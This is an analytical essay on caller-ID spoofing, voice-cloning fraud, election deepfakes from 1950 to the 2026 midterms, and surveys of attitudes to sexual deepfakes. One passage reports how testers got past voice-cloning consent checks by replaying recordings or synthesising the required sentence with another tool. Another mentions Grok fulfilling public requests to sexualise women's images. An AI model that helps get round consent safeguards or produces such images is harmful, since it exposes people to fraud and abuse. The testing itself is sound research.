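Telephone calls once came with no evidence of who was speaking, and caller identification was meant to provide some. Internet calling then let callers display any number they wanted. Salesmen and fraudsters chose numbers with the recipient's area code because people are more likely to answer a call that looks local.

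Some callers have legitimate reasons to display a false number. A doctor ringing from home may want the surgery's number to show, and a women's refuge may need to hide its location. The Truth in Caller ID Act, which President Obama signed in December 2010, therefore forbids sending misleading caller information only when the sender intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation.

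The commission has used the act against some very large operations. In 2018 it fined Adrian Abramovich, a Florida telemarketer, $120 million for about 96 million calls in three months of 2016, many of them offering holidays supposedly from companies such as Marriott and Expedia. In 2021 it fined two Texas telemarketers $225 million over roughly a billion calls about health insurance.

In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* found that the FCC had collected only $6,790 of the $208.4 million in fines it had imposed on robocallers since 2015. These offenders lived in the United States and the government knew their names, but the commission can't collect a fine itself. It has to ask the Justice Department to sue, and a robocalling business may have nothing left by then.

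In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress required phone companies to authenticate calls with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's company attaches a digital signature with a grade of A, B, or C. An A means the company knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number, a B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's company checks the signature and can use the grade to label or block the call. Large carriers had to start in June 2021.

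The signature doesn't show that a caller is honest, because a scammer can rent a genuine number. The signature is also lost when a call passes through older equipment. YouMail, a call-blocking company, counted about 58 billion robocalls to Americans in 2019 and more than 50 billion in 2024, though many of those were reminders from pharmacies and similar businesses.

But those who must comply are now phone companies, which need one another's networks. The FCC keeps a register of carriers that have filed plans against illegal robocalls, and other carriers must refuse traffic from any carrier it removes. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 at once. This exclusion resembles the shunning that Ellickson's ranchers practised, except that a regulator decides whom to shun.

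### The Biden call and its aftermath

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's urged Democrats to save their votes for November. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who knew nothing about the call.

Investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals. Phillips's campaign condemned the call and said it had known nothing about it. Kramer had paid a New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that the work took less than twenty minutes and the software cost a dollar. ElevenLabs, whose tool he used, suspended the account.

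On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so nobody may use one in such calls without the recipient's prior consent. The commission acted quickly because it was only interpreting an existing statute. But its ruling is less secure than a statute, since the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that trial judges need not follow the commission's reading of the 1991 law.

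The ruling came too late to apply to Kramer's calls. In September 2024 the commission fined him $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act for displaying Sullivan's number. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, gave them an A, the highest grade, without checking that the caller had the right to use the number. It agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

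New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for attempting to suppress votes and for impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the call but argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. He also argued that Biden was not a candidate in it and that the recording never gave Biden's name. He said he had wanted to alert people to the danger of AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

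Hardly anyone defended the call, and the authorities identified who was behind it within weeks, so condemnation and detection both worked. The penalties on Kramer himself were mostly ineffective. A jury applied election laws that were not written for a case like his, and a fine has little effect on someone who refuses to pay it. Only the phone company paid, because it wanted to stay in business.

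### Cloned voices in fraud

Fraudsters do not want publicity, as Kramer eventually did. In its report for 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time. It counted 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to SmarterArticles, or about $40,000 a complaint. Investment fraud accounted for roughly $632 million of the losses. The total covers all uses of AI, not only cloned voices, and the FBI considers it a minimum because it includes only what victims recognise and report. For comparison, Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

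In July 2025, the Tampa television station WFLA reported a typical family-impersonation scam. A woman in Dover, Florida, answered a call and heard what she thought was her daughter sobbing that she had hit a pregnant woman with her car. A man claiming to be a lawyer then asked for $15,000 in bail. The mother withdrew the cash and gave it to a driver who came to the house. When the callers asked for more, relatives rang the daughter, who was safe at work. The family believes the callers cloned her voice from videos online. That is plausible, but victims seldom have a recording to test, and scammers fooled people by crying on the phone long before AI.

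A fake is often only the first step in a scam. Deborah Friesen, a second Ontario woman whose case SmarterArticles retells from CTV News, put $13,000 into a scheme after seeing a fake video of the Canadian prime minister. She added $70,000 after months of daily phone calls from a man who had become something close to a friend and who, as far as anyone knows, was using his own voice.

Listeners are poor at spotting synthetic speech. In a May 2026 study by Nicolas Müller and Wei Herng Choong, 1,768 people judged recordings from 138 speech systems. They recognised synthetic speech 71.2 percent of the time, little worse than the 72.9 percent in a comparable 2021 study. But they recognised speech from the best commercial services only 61.3 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

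Voice-cloning services could in principle ask whose voice a customer is cloning. In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of six of them. Four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio, and required little more than ticking a box to confirm that they had the right to do so. Descript required a recorded statement of consent. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers got around this by playing an existing recording through a computer's speakers.

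The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a tougher test in 2024 with the voices of well-known politicians, and got a convincing clone in 193 of 240 attempts. Some tools required the speaker to read out a particular sentence, so the researchers used another company's tool to generate it in the politician's voice. One company's weak consent check could therefore undermine another's stronger one. The companies may have tightened their checks since, but as with image generators, anyone can download a free model and run it at home without a consent check.

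### Why condemning fraud does so little

Fraud is almost universally condemned, so the trouble can't be a weak norm. Part of the explanation is that refusal does the offender little harm. Suppose a gang makes 10,000 calls at two cents each, and one person pays $15,000 (only the $15,000, from the Florida payment, is a real figure). The other 9,999 may despise the callers and hang up, but those calls cost the gang only about $200. The gang can do very well while nearly everyone it calls rejects it, whereas a rancher would be ruined if all his neighbours refused to deal with him.

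The opinions that influence the callers usually come from other callers. Some callers have no choice about the work. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminal groups were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. Someone who faces a beating for missing a quota may disapprove of fraud as much as anyone else and still have to commit it.

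The call also exploits a different norm, that parents should help their children immediately and without questioning them, which is why the woman in Florida paid. Victims often feel ashamed afterwards, though the thief is the one who should, and some tell nobody, so their cases are missing from the statistics.

Law faces the same obstacle as social norms, because a prosecutor also has to know who is responsible. Prosecutors also need a foreign government to arrest the suspect and a bank that still holds the money. Longer sentences do not help much when the chance of being caught is tiny, as the earlier deterrence example showed. In August 2026, after the two Canadian cases, Ontario minister Stephen Crawford asked the federal government to ban deepfakes outright, with heavy fines and prison. Such a ban would give gangs already risking prison for fraud little additional reason to stop.

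A statute can make somebody within its reach pay for a fraud, which disapproval mostly can't. Since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money within the country, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Most people wouldn't call either bank's conduct wicked, so shaming would not have produced that arrangement. The rule gives both banks a reason to question an unusual payment, wherever the caller is.

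Norms can still help potential victims protect themselves. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word and ask for it when a relative calls in distress. Families can do this without knowing who the caller is, and they benefit from it themselves. But it depends on a frightened parent remembering to ask.

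## Faked images in election campaigns

Fraud gangs are hard to shame because nobody knows who they are. A campaign that fakes an image of an opponent should be easier to shame, because it usually has a candidate, an office and a need for votes. The best-documented test of this came in Maryland, decades before AI-generated images, when senators questioned the makers of a fake under oath.

### Tydings and Browder

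In 1950 Millard Tydings, a Democratic senator, was running for a fifth term. He had just led an inquiry that found Joseph McCarthy's claims about Communists in the State Department baseless. McCarthy decided to take revenge, according to the historian David Kaiser in Time's *Ted Cruz Is Not the First Politician to Cause Controversy*, and his staff went to work for the Republican candidate, John Marshall Butler. In the last days of the campaign, Maryland households received a four-page tabloid called *From the Record*. A faked picture on its back page showed Tydings listening closely to the Communist leader Earl Browder, who had only testified before Tydings's committee.

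According to the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (1951), Garvin Tankersley, an editor at the *Washington Times-Herald*, found real photographs of Tydings and Browder at the hearing, but the two men weren't close enough together. He had the paper's art department reverse a recent picture of Browder and join it to a 1938 picture of Tydings listening to election returns. The caption called the result a "composite picture," but the senators thought most people would take it at first sight for a real photograph.

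Lawyers for the *Times-Herald* read the proofs and advised that nothing in them was libellous, and the newspaper then printed 500,000 copies. Butler's campaign distributed 303,206 of them by post and door to door. One campaign worker, William Christopher, destroyed some on his own initiative because he thought they insulted people's intelligence. This is the kind of restraint a norm is supposed to produce, but he could reach only a small part of the print run.

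Butler won by 43,111 votes. Tydings complained, and a subcommittee of two Democrats and two Republicans heard 49 witnesses in early 1951. Its members wrote that the picture had met with "universal condemnation." Butler's campaign manager, Jon Jonkel, said he had disapproved of it, and the campaign treasurer called it "stupid, puerile, and in bad taste." Tankersley, however, saw nothing wrong with it. Jean Kerr, who worked for McCarthy, defended the tabloid but called the composite "a lazy man's way of doing it." Most of those who disowned the picture did so only after the election, when senators were asking them about it.

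The subcommittee concluded that the tabloid had some effect on the vote but not a dominant one, since Marylanders were also angry about a sales tax and the whole country was moving towards the Republicans. The size of Butler's win supports this, because reversing it would have required about 21,600 of his voters to choose Tydings instead, or one for every 14 copies distributed. A picture in the bottom corner of page four is unlikely to have changed that many votes, though the tabloid also carried stories that blamed Tydings for arms shortages and casualties in Korea.

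Senator William Jenner, an Indiana Republican, went further in his dissent in *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (Jenner 1951). He quoted an interview from the week after the election in which Tydings mainly blamed a bitter Democratic primary for governor and ranked the propaganda about his inquiry second. Jenner also pointed out that Tydings had never sued for libel. Jenner had a motive to play down the fake, because he wanted to show that voters had punished Tydings for going easy on Communists. The interview is still evidence against the claim that one picture cost Tydings his seat.

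The subcommittee decided not to recommend unseating Butler. No Senate rule defined improper campaigning, and the members thought it unfair to write one afterwards and apply it to him. Jonkel pleaded guilty to breaking Maryland's election laws, but for failing to report money, not for the picture. Butler said he had known nothing of how the picture was made. He hired the editorial writer who had supervised the tabloid's stories as his administrative assistant, won re-election in 1956 and stayed in the Senate until 1963. The Senate did condemn McCarthy in 1954, four years after the election. One of its two grounds was an offence against fellow senators, his refusal to cooperate with an inquiry into his conduct that the Maryland report had helped to prompt.

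### What became of the senators' request

The subcommittee asked for both law and norms. It wanted Congress to outlaw composites that misrepresented a candidate, and it wanted the law to cover voice recordings and films as well as newspaper pictures. It also urged the two parties to condemn unfounded attacks on a rival's loyalty and to set up a standing committee of respected members. The senators wrote that such a committee "can do as much as the enactment of laws."

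Maryland passed a state law on composite photographs in 1951. In the same Congress, a House committee studying campaign spending discussed an impartial commission to supervise election practices. But Congress never passed the proposed federal ban.

The voluntary half of the request was more successful. JTA's *Interfaith Body Formulates Code Against Religious Bias in Elections* reports that the Fair Campaign Practices Committee began in 1954 at Congress's suggestion and sent candidates for Congress and the presidency a code each year. Signers promised to condemn material that falsified the facts about an opponent or cast unfounded doubt on his loyalty. The committee's only sanction was publicity, since it could not fine or disqualify anyone.

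Party leaders readily signed such promises. JTA's *Republicans and Democrats Ban Religious Bias in Election Campaign* describes how both national chairmen pledged fair play and sent individual pledges to 1,047 candidates for Congress, leaving voters to enforce them. In 1960, when the Democrats had nominated a Catholic, John F. Kennedy, the chairmen signed the committee's code. At the signing, the committee's chairman, Charles Taft, told them that religious issues were emerging "all over the country," according to JTA's *Republican Democratic Leaders Sign Pledge Against Religious Bias*.

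Time (1974) reported that the committee had received 49 complaints about that year's campaign, the first after the Watergate scandal. Its director, Samuel Archibald, said that many Democratic challengers were "tasting victory" while many Republican incumbents sensed defeat, so both were tempted to make unfair attacks. That is few complaints for a national election, but the figure depends on how many victims thought complaining was worthwhile, and it doesn't show what candidates would have done without the code. The committee's clearest achievement was getting both parties to publicly state the same rule for years.

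In *Rev. Rul. 76-456* (1976), the Internal Revenue Service ruled that a tax-exempt body may publish a code of fair campaigning but may not ask candidates to sign it, because the names of those who signed or refused might influence voters. Such a code was supposed to work by influencing voters. The ruling names no organisation, but it describes one very much like the committee. It meant that a group relying on tax-deductible gifts could still promote fair campaigning but could no longer shame particular candidates.

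Later groups revived the idea locally. In Minnesota, 100 legislative candidates signed a voluntary advertising code against distorting or retouching pictures, according to the Minnesota Daily, but a few prominent candidates did not. Candidates who intend to campaign fairly lose nothing by signing such a code, so a long list of signatures shows little about how other candidates will behave.

### Pledges against deepfakes

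In May 2023 the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), whose members make much of the country's campaign advertising, adopted the strictest AI policy in the field. The AAPC (2023) calls deepfakes a deception with "no place in legitimate, ethical campaigns" and bans its members from using them. Labelling a deepfake does not excuse it, contrary to the reasoning behind the Tydings caption. The association can sanction members, refuses to give awards to deepfake adverts, and encourages media companies not to carry them. The policy allows satire if the audience knows it is satire.

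The association's board, which includes both Republicans and Democrats, was unanimous, according to an AAPC press release. But the policy binds only members and does not commit the association to publishing complaints or outcomes, so outsiders can't easily tell how often the association has enforced it.

Other groups made promises of their own.

| Pledge | What signatories promised | Who signed | Penalty | Record |
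|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies' accord, February 2024 | To detect and counter deceptive AI content about candidates and voting | 20 companies at first, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X | None | No duty to report figures. In July 2024 X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a video with a cloned Kamala Harris voice and left out its parody label |
| Code for the European Parliament elections, April 2024 | Not to misrepresent candidates with AI, and to label AI content | Europe-wide party federations | None | The research group AI Forensics found around 50 AI images from French parties, none of them labelled |
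| German fairness agreement, December 2024 | Not to put invented words into rivals' mouths with deepfakes | The main parties, without the far-right AfD | None | The AfD campaigned with many AI images, but had promised nothing |

The technology companies' promise mostly covered what their users did and left each company to judge its own efforts. The French images broke the European code's promise about labels, but most were not deepfakes and showed invented people, such as crowds of migrants, rather than real opponents. The federations had signed that code, but national parties ran the campaigns. The German agreement has the same weakness as the robots.txt file that Lemley described, because the party most inclined to use AI aggressively did not join.

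Even so, the German promise may have reflected a real norm. Weeks before the agreement, a Social Democratic member of parliament had deleted a doctored video of the conservative leader Friedrich Merz after criticism, including from his own side.

### True words and false pictures

On October 17, 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which helps to elect Republican senators, released an advert in which an AI-made Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grinned about a government shutdown. NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes the fake Schumer repeating the line "Every day gets better for us." The real Schumer had said this to a Punchbowl News reporter, as NOTUS confirmed, but not on camera. A small box in the corner read "AI Generated," which The Washington Times (2025) described as easy to miss.

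A spokeswoman for the committee defended the advert by saying, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words." The managers of *The March of Time* had relied on the same principle when they let actors imitate Roosevelt. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *GOP turns Schumer print quotes into AI-generated video* (2025) noted that the advert ended with a close-up of a wide grin, which no quotation could justify. The consultants define a deepfake as realistic and intended to mislead voters about a candidate, so the Republican committee could answer that it had misled nobody about what Schumer said. Like Bicchieri's villagers who mended their roofs at night, the committee accepted the rule against lying but arranged matters so that the rule seemed not to apply.

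Consultants have openly debated the use of deepfakes in campaigns. Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’* mentions the Schumer advert alongside a fake radio advert posted by a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, which used an AI version of Governor Maura Healey's voice. Nine days before the Schumer advert appeared, the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) launched a guide to complying with deepfake laws, according to its announcement. *A Practical Guide for Campaigns Navigating Synthetic Media Laws* says that 26 states had passed such laws and that 86 percent of consultants were using AI. The AAPC still had its own ban on deepfakes, so a consultant in a state that requires only a label could follow the law and still break the association's code. Clients are more likely to ask about the law.

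Campaigns soon did without the defence that a deepfake's words were true. In March 2026 the same Republican committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading out his own old social media posts. By June a deepfake from Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with President Trump, showed him in a dress, singing about transgender children. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) collects these and other cases and describes the practice as warping the "unspoken norms" of campaigns. In a Republican primary in Kentucky, one advert showed Representative Thomas Massie holding hands and checking into a hotel with two left-wing Democrats.

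### The midterms of 2026

By early September 2026, researchers had found at least 164 adverts that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI, with $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October the count was 220 adverts and $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). The final total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90 percent of the adverts came from groups affiliated with Republicans (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

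These figures measure AI adverts, not deepfakes. They can include adverts that deceived nobody, such as one for Massie that showed an elephant with Trump's hair. But many adverts showed real people in invented scenes. *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the *New York Times* on one common use, placing opponents beside unpopular figures such as Hillary Clinton. The faked picture of Tydings with Browder used the same technique. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer.

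Democrats used AI too. Jasmine Crockett, who lost the Texas primary to Talarico, used it to enlarge a crowd in one of her adverts. But Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats largely avoided fabricated attack videos and were counting on voters to punish Republicans for using them.

Republicans did badly in November, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his race. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), an NPR report, says Republican strategists responded that campaigns were still learning how to use the tools. The evidence that voters enforced the norm is no better than it was in Maryland. Tydings lost in a good year for Republicans and Talarico won in a bad one, so the fakes may have made little difference to either result. If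 voters did punish deepfakes, the strategists who paid for them have not concluded that they did.

Small races could be different, because mayors often can't get a reply on the evening news the way Senate candidates can. In 2022 a political group put the face of Adrian Perkins, the mayor of Shreveport, Louisiana, on an actor playing a schoolboy in trouble with the principal. The advert carried a label, but Perkins told the Associated Press, in a report carried by SHOOTonline, that it was one of many reasons he lost, because he lacked the money and staff to answer it. As a defeated candidate, he is not a neutral judge of why he lost.

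### When somebody backs down

Some politicians have apologised for AI-generated attacks on rivals, or deleted them, without a court order. Days before the Dutch election of October 2025, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* revealed that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right party were behind an anonymous Facebook page that had posted AI-generated pictures of the left-wing leader Frans Timmermans, including one of police leading him away. Wilders publicly apologised to Timmermans. The same month, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted an AI-generated video mocking his rival Zohran Mamdani, quickly deleted it and blamed a junior staff member.

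The American government has been harder to embarrass. In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph that showed Nekima Levy Armstrong sobbing. Federal agents had arrested Armstrong, a civil-rights lawyer, after a protest at a Minnesota church. The alteration was obvious because the homeland security secretary had already posted the original, in which Armstrong looked calm. When reporters asked about it, a spokesman pointed to a White House official's reply on X, which included the line "The memes will continue." Armstrong was a private citizen in custody, not a candidate for office.

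Wilders and Cuomo backed down when people whose support they needed might have objected. Cuomo, running as an independent, needed Democrats, and many of them found the video racist. Wilders was about to face an election after which other parties would decide whether he could govern. The White House lost nothing it valued. These cases are consistent with the view that the effect of disapproval depends on who disapproves, though nobody can know what Wilders would have done with a secure majority.

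### Laws and courts

According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide by the law firm Wiley, Maryland and Texas broadly ban realistic impersonation meant to deceive voters, while Montana and Virginia let a depicted person sue much as they could for copyright infringement. Other states require a label. Texas was still a centre of deepfake campaigning in 2026. Its 2019 law makes it a crime to publish a deceptive video within 30 days of an election, so the law did not cover the June advert about Talarico.

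The federal government has done less. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked presidential candidates and parties to pledge not to use deceptive deepfakes, and also petitioned the Federal Election Commission for a rule. According to Commissioner Sean Cooksey's statement on the petition, the commission agreed unanimously in August 2023 to ask for comments and received more than 2,000. In September 2024 it issued an interpretation of existing law instead of a new rule, as The Conference Board's *FEC Interpretive Rule on AI in Political Ads* (2024) describes. The existing law forbids a campaign to pose as its opponent's campaign, so it doesn't cover an attack advert that carries its sponsor's logo, however false the pictures are.

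The most important court case grew out of the Harris video that Musk shared. Its maker, Christopher Kohls, had labelled it a parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal, and in September 2024 he signed laws against deceptive election content. One let people sue those who knowingly distributed such content near an election, and another required large platforms to block or label it. Kohls sued the state immediately.

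In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the first law, and he struck it down in August 2025. Because the law singled out speech by its content, the state needed a compelling reason for it and could restrict no more speech than that reason required. Kuckuk (2025), summarising the ruling in testimony to Vermont's legislature, said that protecting elections was a good enough reason but the law was not narrow enough. It covered harmless exaggeration as well as fraud, and the label it required was so large that it could fill the screen of a satirical video. Mendez called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel." He also rejected the law on platforms, because Section 230 protects companies from liability for what users post.

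A federal judge also overturned Hawaii's law on free-speech grounds, after a challenge by the satirical website the Babylon Bee. Minnesota's criminal ban survived an early challenge in January 2025, but the judge did not decide whether it was constitutional. She found that Kohls's labelled parodies were not at risk under it and that the other challenger, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue.

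The senators of 1951 assumed that the First Amendment could never have been meant to protect a picture like the Tydings composite. In 1964 the Supreme Court made it much harder for politicians to win libel cases, and in 2012 it held that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is false. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements in campaigns in 2016. A law modelled on the 1951 proposal would meet much more resistance in court today.

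### The free-speech case for norms

People who would rely on norms rather than law to deal with political fakes worry first about who decides what is deceptive. Under a law, an official whose party is competing in the election would decide, and prosecutors could choose which side's exaggerations to pursue. Newsom, for example, attacked a video that mocked his own party's candidate. Voters, rivals and journalists also make mistakes, but they can't jail people for satire.

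A second argument for norms is that a compulsory label spoils many satirical jokes, and the best jokes are sometimes ones that people might briefly believe. The test in the consultants' code is whether the audience is in on the joke, which colleagues can judge case by case but a statute has to define in advance. Defenders of norms can add that candidates are unusually able to answer back, and that libel law still covers knowing lies that damage someone's reputation.

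Libel law did little to help Tydings, though. The newspaper's lawyers had cleared the tabloid before it went to press, and his reply came on the eve of the election. The subcommittee rejected the argument that people should judge such charges for themselves, on the grounds that voters did not have enough reliable information to do so. That reasoning applies less to an obvious cartoon of a candidate shovelling money into a furnace than to a realistic clip released two days before a vote. A law limited to realistic, unlabelled fakes of candidates in the last days of a campaign would have a better chance in court than California's. It also would not affect most of what campaigns did in 2026.

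Many states have chosen labels, a milder option. Kuckuk told Vermont's legislators that labels had small effects and that research had not clearly shown they work, though a label might hurt the campaign that uses AI. If it does, campaigns have a reason to hide their use of AI, which fits the missing disclaimers of 2026. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for how often campaigns failed to disclose.

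### When only the other side objects

Condemnation of campaign fakes is common, and even the people who make campaign adverts share some of it. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a survey in which 65 percent of consultants put deepfakes among their top three worries about AI in campaigns. Condemnation still fails to restrain campaigns, because most of it comes from people who were never going to vote for the candidate.

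In a hypothetical state, each side has 450,000 loyal voters and another 100,000 people are undecided. One campaign's deepfake persuades 5,000 people to vote for its candidate instead of the rival, which moves the margin by 10,000 votes. If 1 percent of the campaign's own supporters stay home in disgust, it loses 4,500 votes, for a net gain of 5,500. Anger among the rival's loyal voters does not reduce that gain unless it brings more of them to the polls.

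There is some reason for hope, because by the same numbers a deepfake stops helping its maker once about 2.2 percent of the maker's supporters desert, or one in 45. The norm therefore needs only a small group of supporters who care more about the fake than about the result. They are scarce in a general election, where deserting helps the party they oppose. In a primary they could switch to a similar candidate without giving up much, so fakes should be rarer there. But several of Axios's worst examples come from Republican primaries in Kentucky and Georgia, which suggests that many voters don't mind very much, or that campaigns believe they don't.

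Supporters can also forgive a fake because they think it illustrates something true. Tankersley told the senators that he had only done what he had always done when illustrating stories. In 2016 Ted Cruz's presidential campaign published a faked photograph of his rival Marco Rubio shaking hands with Barack Obama. The campaign did not deny that the photograph was fake, and accused Rubio of trying to distract voters from his liberal record. Someone who already believes that Tydings was soft on Communists, or that Rubio was close to Obama, may see the picture as unfair only in its details.

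Responsibility is also easy to spread. Butler had let Jonkel run his whole campaign, and the tabloid named a group called Young Democrats for Butler, which the subcommittee found to be a false front. The subcommittee called Butler's position "studied ignorance" and wanted a law that made candidates responsible for what their managers did. Outside groups now make many of the attacks, so a candidate can benefit from one without having approved it.

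Restraint by one side is also fragile. Public Citizen argued that AI favours neither party except in its "willingness to use it for deceptive, nefarious, and malicious purposes." Bicchieri argues that most people follow a norm only while they expect others to, and Democrats have now watched their opponents spend well over $100 million on AI adverts. The Democrats' restraint in 2026 may have come from principle or from a belief that voters dislike fakes, and it could end if a close race seemed to prove that belief wrong. Before the midterms, they promised to require disclosure by law if they won Congress, which would bind both parties.

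The consultants asked broadcasters to refuse deepfakes from everybody, but federal law prevents them from censoring an advert that a legally qualified candidate has paid for. Broadcasters can refuse adverts from outside groups, and platforms can refuse any advert.

The next campaigns may also be harder to monitor. Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered in 2026 will help them aim adverts at very specific audiences. Millions of people saw the Schumer advert, including Schumer's supporters as well as reporters who could find the original quotation. If a campaign shows a deepfake only to the few thousand voters most likely to enjoy it, the people who would object may never learn that it exists.

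## What surveys find people condemn

A norm against deepfakes depends on people thinking them wrong and knowing that others do too. Pollsters can measure private disapproval fairly directly, and they find a great deal of it for sexual deepfakes, though less for some acts than others. It is harder to measure whether people know how widely others share their view.

### The British police survey

In April 2025 Crest Advisory, a British consultancy on policing and justice, surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police's chief scientific adviser. Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) report in *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* that 92 percent agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. But about 25 percent accepted, or felt neutral about, people viewing, making, sharing or selling one without the consent of the person shown. At least 17 percent must therefore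 have thought sexual deepfakes harmful and still not objected. They may not have thought the harm very serious, since most respondents thought having a phone stolen was worse.

*Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), a press release from the National Police Chiefs' Council, describes a survey scenario in which someone makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells them about it, and shares it with other people after an argument. Thirteen percent of respondents said this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and another 9 percent were neutral. The council's headline figure of one in four likewise combines people who saw nothing wrong with people who took no side. Because the wording joins law and morals, the figures don't show how many people find the partner's conduct contemptible but would keep the police out of it, and the case for relying on norms depends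 on such people.

The survey matched the country on sex, age, ethnicity and region, but Crest Advisory told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, that the survey's design made it inappropriate to generalise the results to the wider population. Some respondents may also have answered carelessly. About 100 said they had been victims of a sexual deepfake, and 51 percent of them said they had gone to the police. Only 4 percent of people who report intimate image abuse to Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline have also told the police. The two groups differ, but the gap is very wide. A few careless answers would hardly affect a figure of 92 percent, but they could greatly inflate one of 13 percent.

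Tolerant respondents were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography, to feel positive about AI and to hold misogynistic views. According to LBC, a British radio station, the researchers called the link with age and sex limited.

### Teenagers and the question of harm

The American evidence on young people comes mainly from Thorn, a nonprofit that works to protect children from sexual abuse. Its *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports an autumn 2024 survey that asked 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 whether deepfake nudes of real people harm the person shown. Eighty-four percent said yes, 7 percent said it depends and 9 percent said no. The sexes differed little overall, with 85 percent of women and girls and 81 percent of men and boys saying yes. The gap was widest at ages 13 and 14, where 90 percent of girls and 82 percent of boys saw harm.

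The other 16 percent's answers don't amount to approval. A 13-year-old boy who saw no harm wrote that "of course it's wrong" to make such pictures, but that they are fake. This was the most common reason among respondents who saw no harm, given by 28 percent of them. Thorn then asked everyone who had answered "no" or "it depends" what would make them more likely to see harm. The most common answer, from 40 percent, was that viewers believed the picture was real. Like press photographers, these respondents judged a picture by whether it deceives the viewer.

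Seventy-three percent of these young Americans also thought it was illegal for someone under 18 to make a deepfake nude of an adult, though no federal law forbade it at the time. Their answers therefore don't show what people would condemn if they thought the law allowed it. The British survey comes closer, because only 14 percent of its respondents knew of the current legislation on deepfakes.

### Making, sharing, asking and watching

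A larger survey provides a baseline from before the recent image generators spread. In May and June 2023, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries: Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States. Respondents rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 ("definitely should not") to 2 ("definitely should"). The table gives the differences between average ratings.

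| Rated as more deserving of criminal punishment | Rated as less deserving | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a sexual deepfake of an ordinary person | Watching one | 0.68 |
| Filming or photographing someone without consent | Making a sexual deepfake of them | 0.56 |
| Paying someone to make a sexual deepfake | Making it yourself | 0.33 |
| Posting a real intimate image without consent | Sharing a sexual deepfake | 0.27 |
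| Watching a sexual deepfake of an ordinary person | Watching one of a celebrity | 0.03 |

Respondents in every country objected least to watching deepfakes. *Violation of my body* (2024) found a similar pattern among 315 people in the United States who were asked about imagined deepfakes of themselves. They strongly opposed anyone making one without their consent and opposed sharing even more, especially if it showed a sexual act, but some found it more acceptable for people to seek such material out. Their views also varied with their gender, their relationship to the maker and their beliefs about sexual consent.

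People who post deepfakes usually want an audience, and a norm that excuses watching does little to remove that motive. Leniency about watching is still understandable, since one more viewer adds little to the harm a victim can see.

The result on paying is more surprising. The researchers suggested that respondents took the extra trouble as a sign of malice. If so, people may judge a request to a chatbot more gently because it is free and takes one sentence, even though the resulting picture of the woman is the same. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) documents users of X making such requests of Grok in public, which suggests that they weren't very afraid of what onlookers would think.

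Respondents judged sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of ordinary people almost the same way, but more said they had seen one of a celebrity (about 6.2 percent) than one of an ordinary person (2.9 percent). That gap may only reflect supply, since celebrities were the usual targets. Both figures are low because people who knew little about deepfakes were not asked. Men and women differed much more. Women rated watching a celebrity deepfake 0.58 points more deserving of punishment than men did, and men were 3.5 times as likely to say they had watched one.

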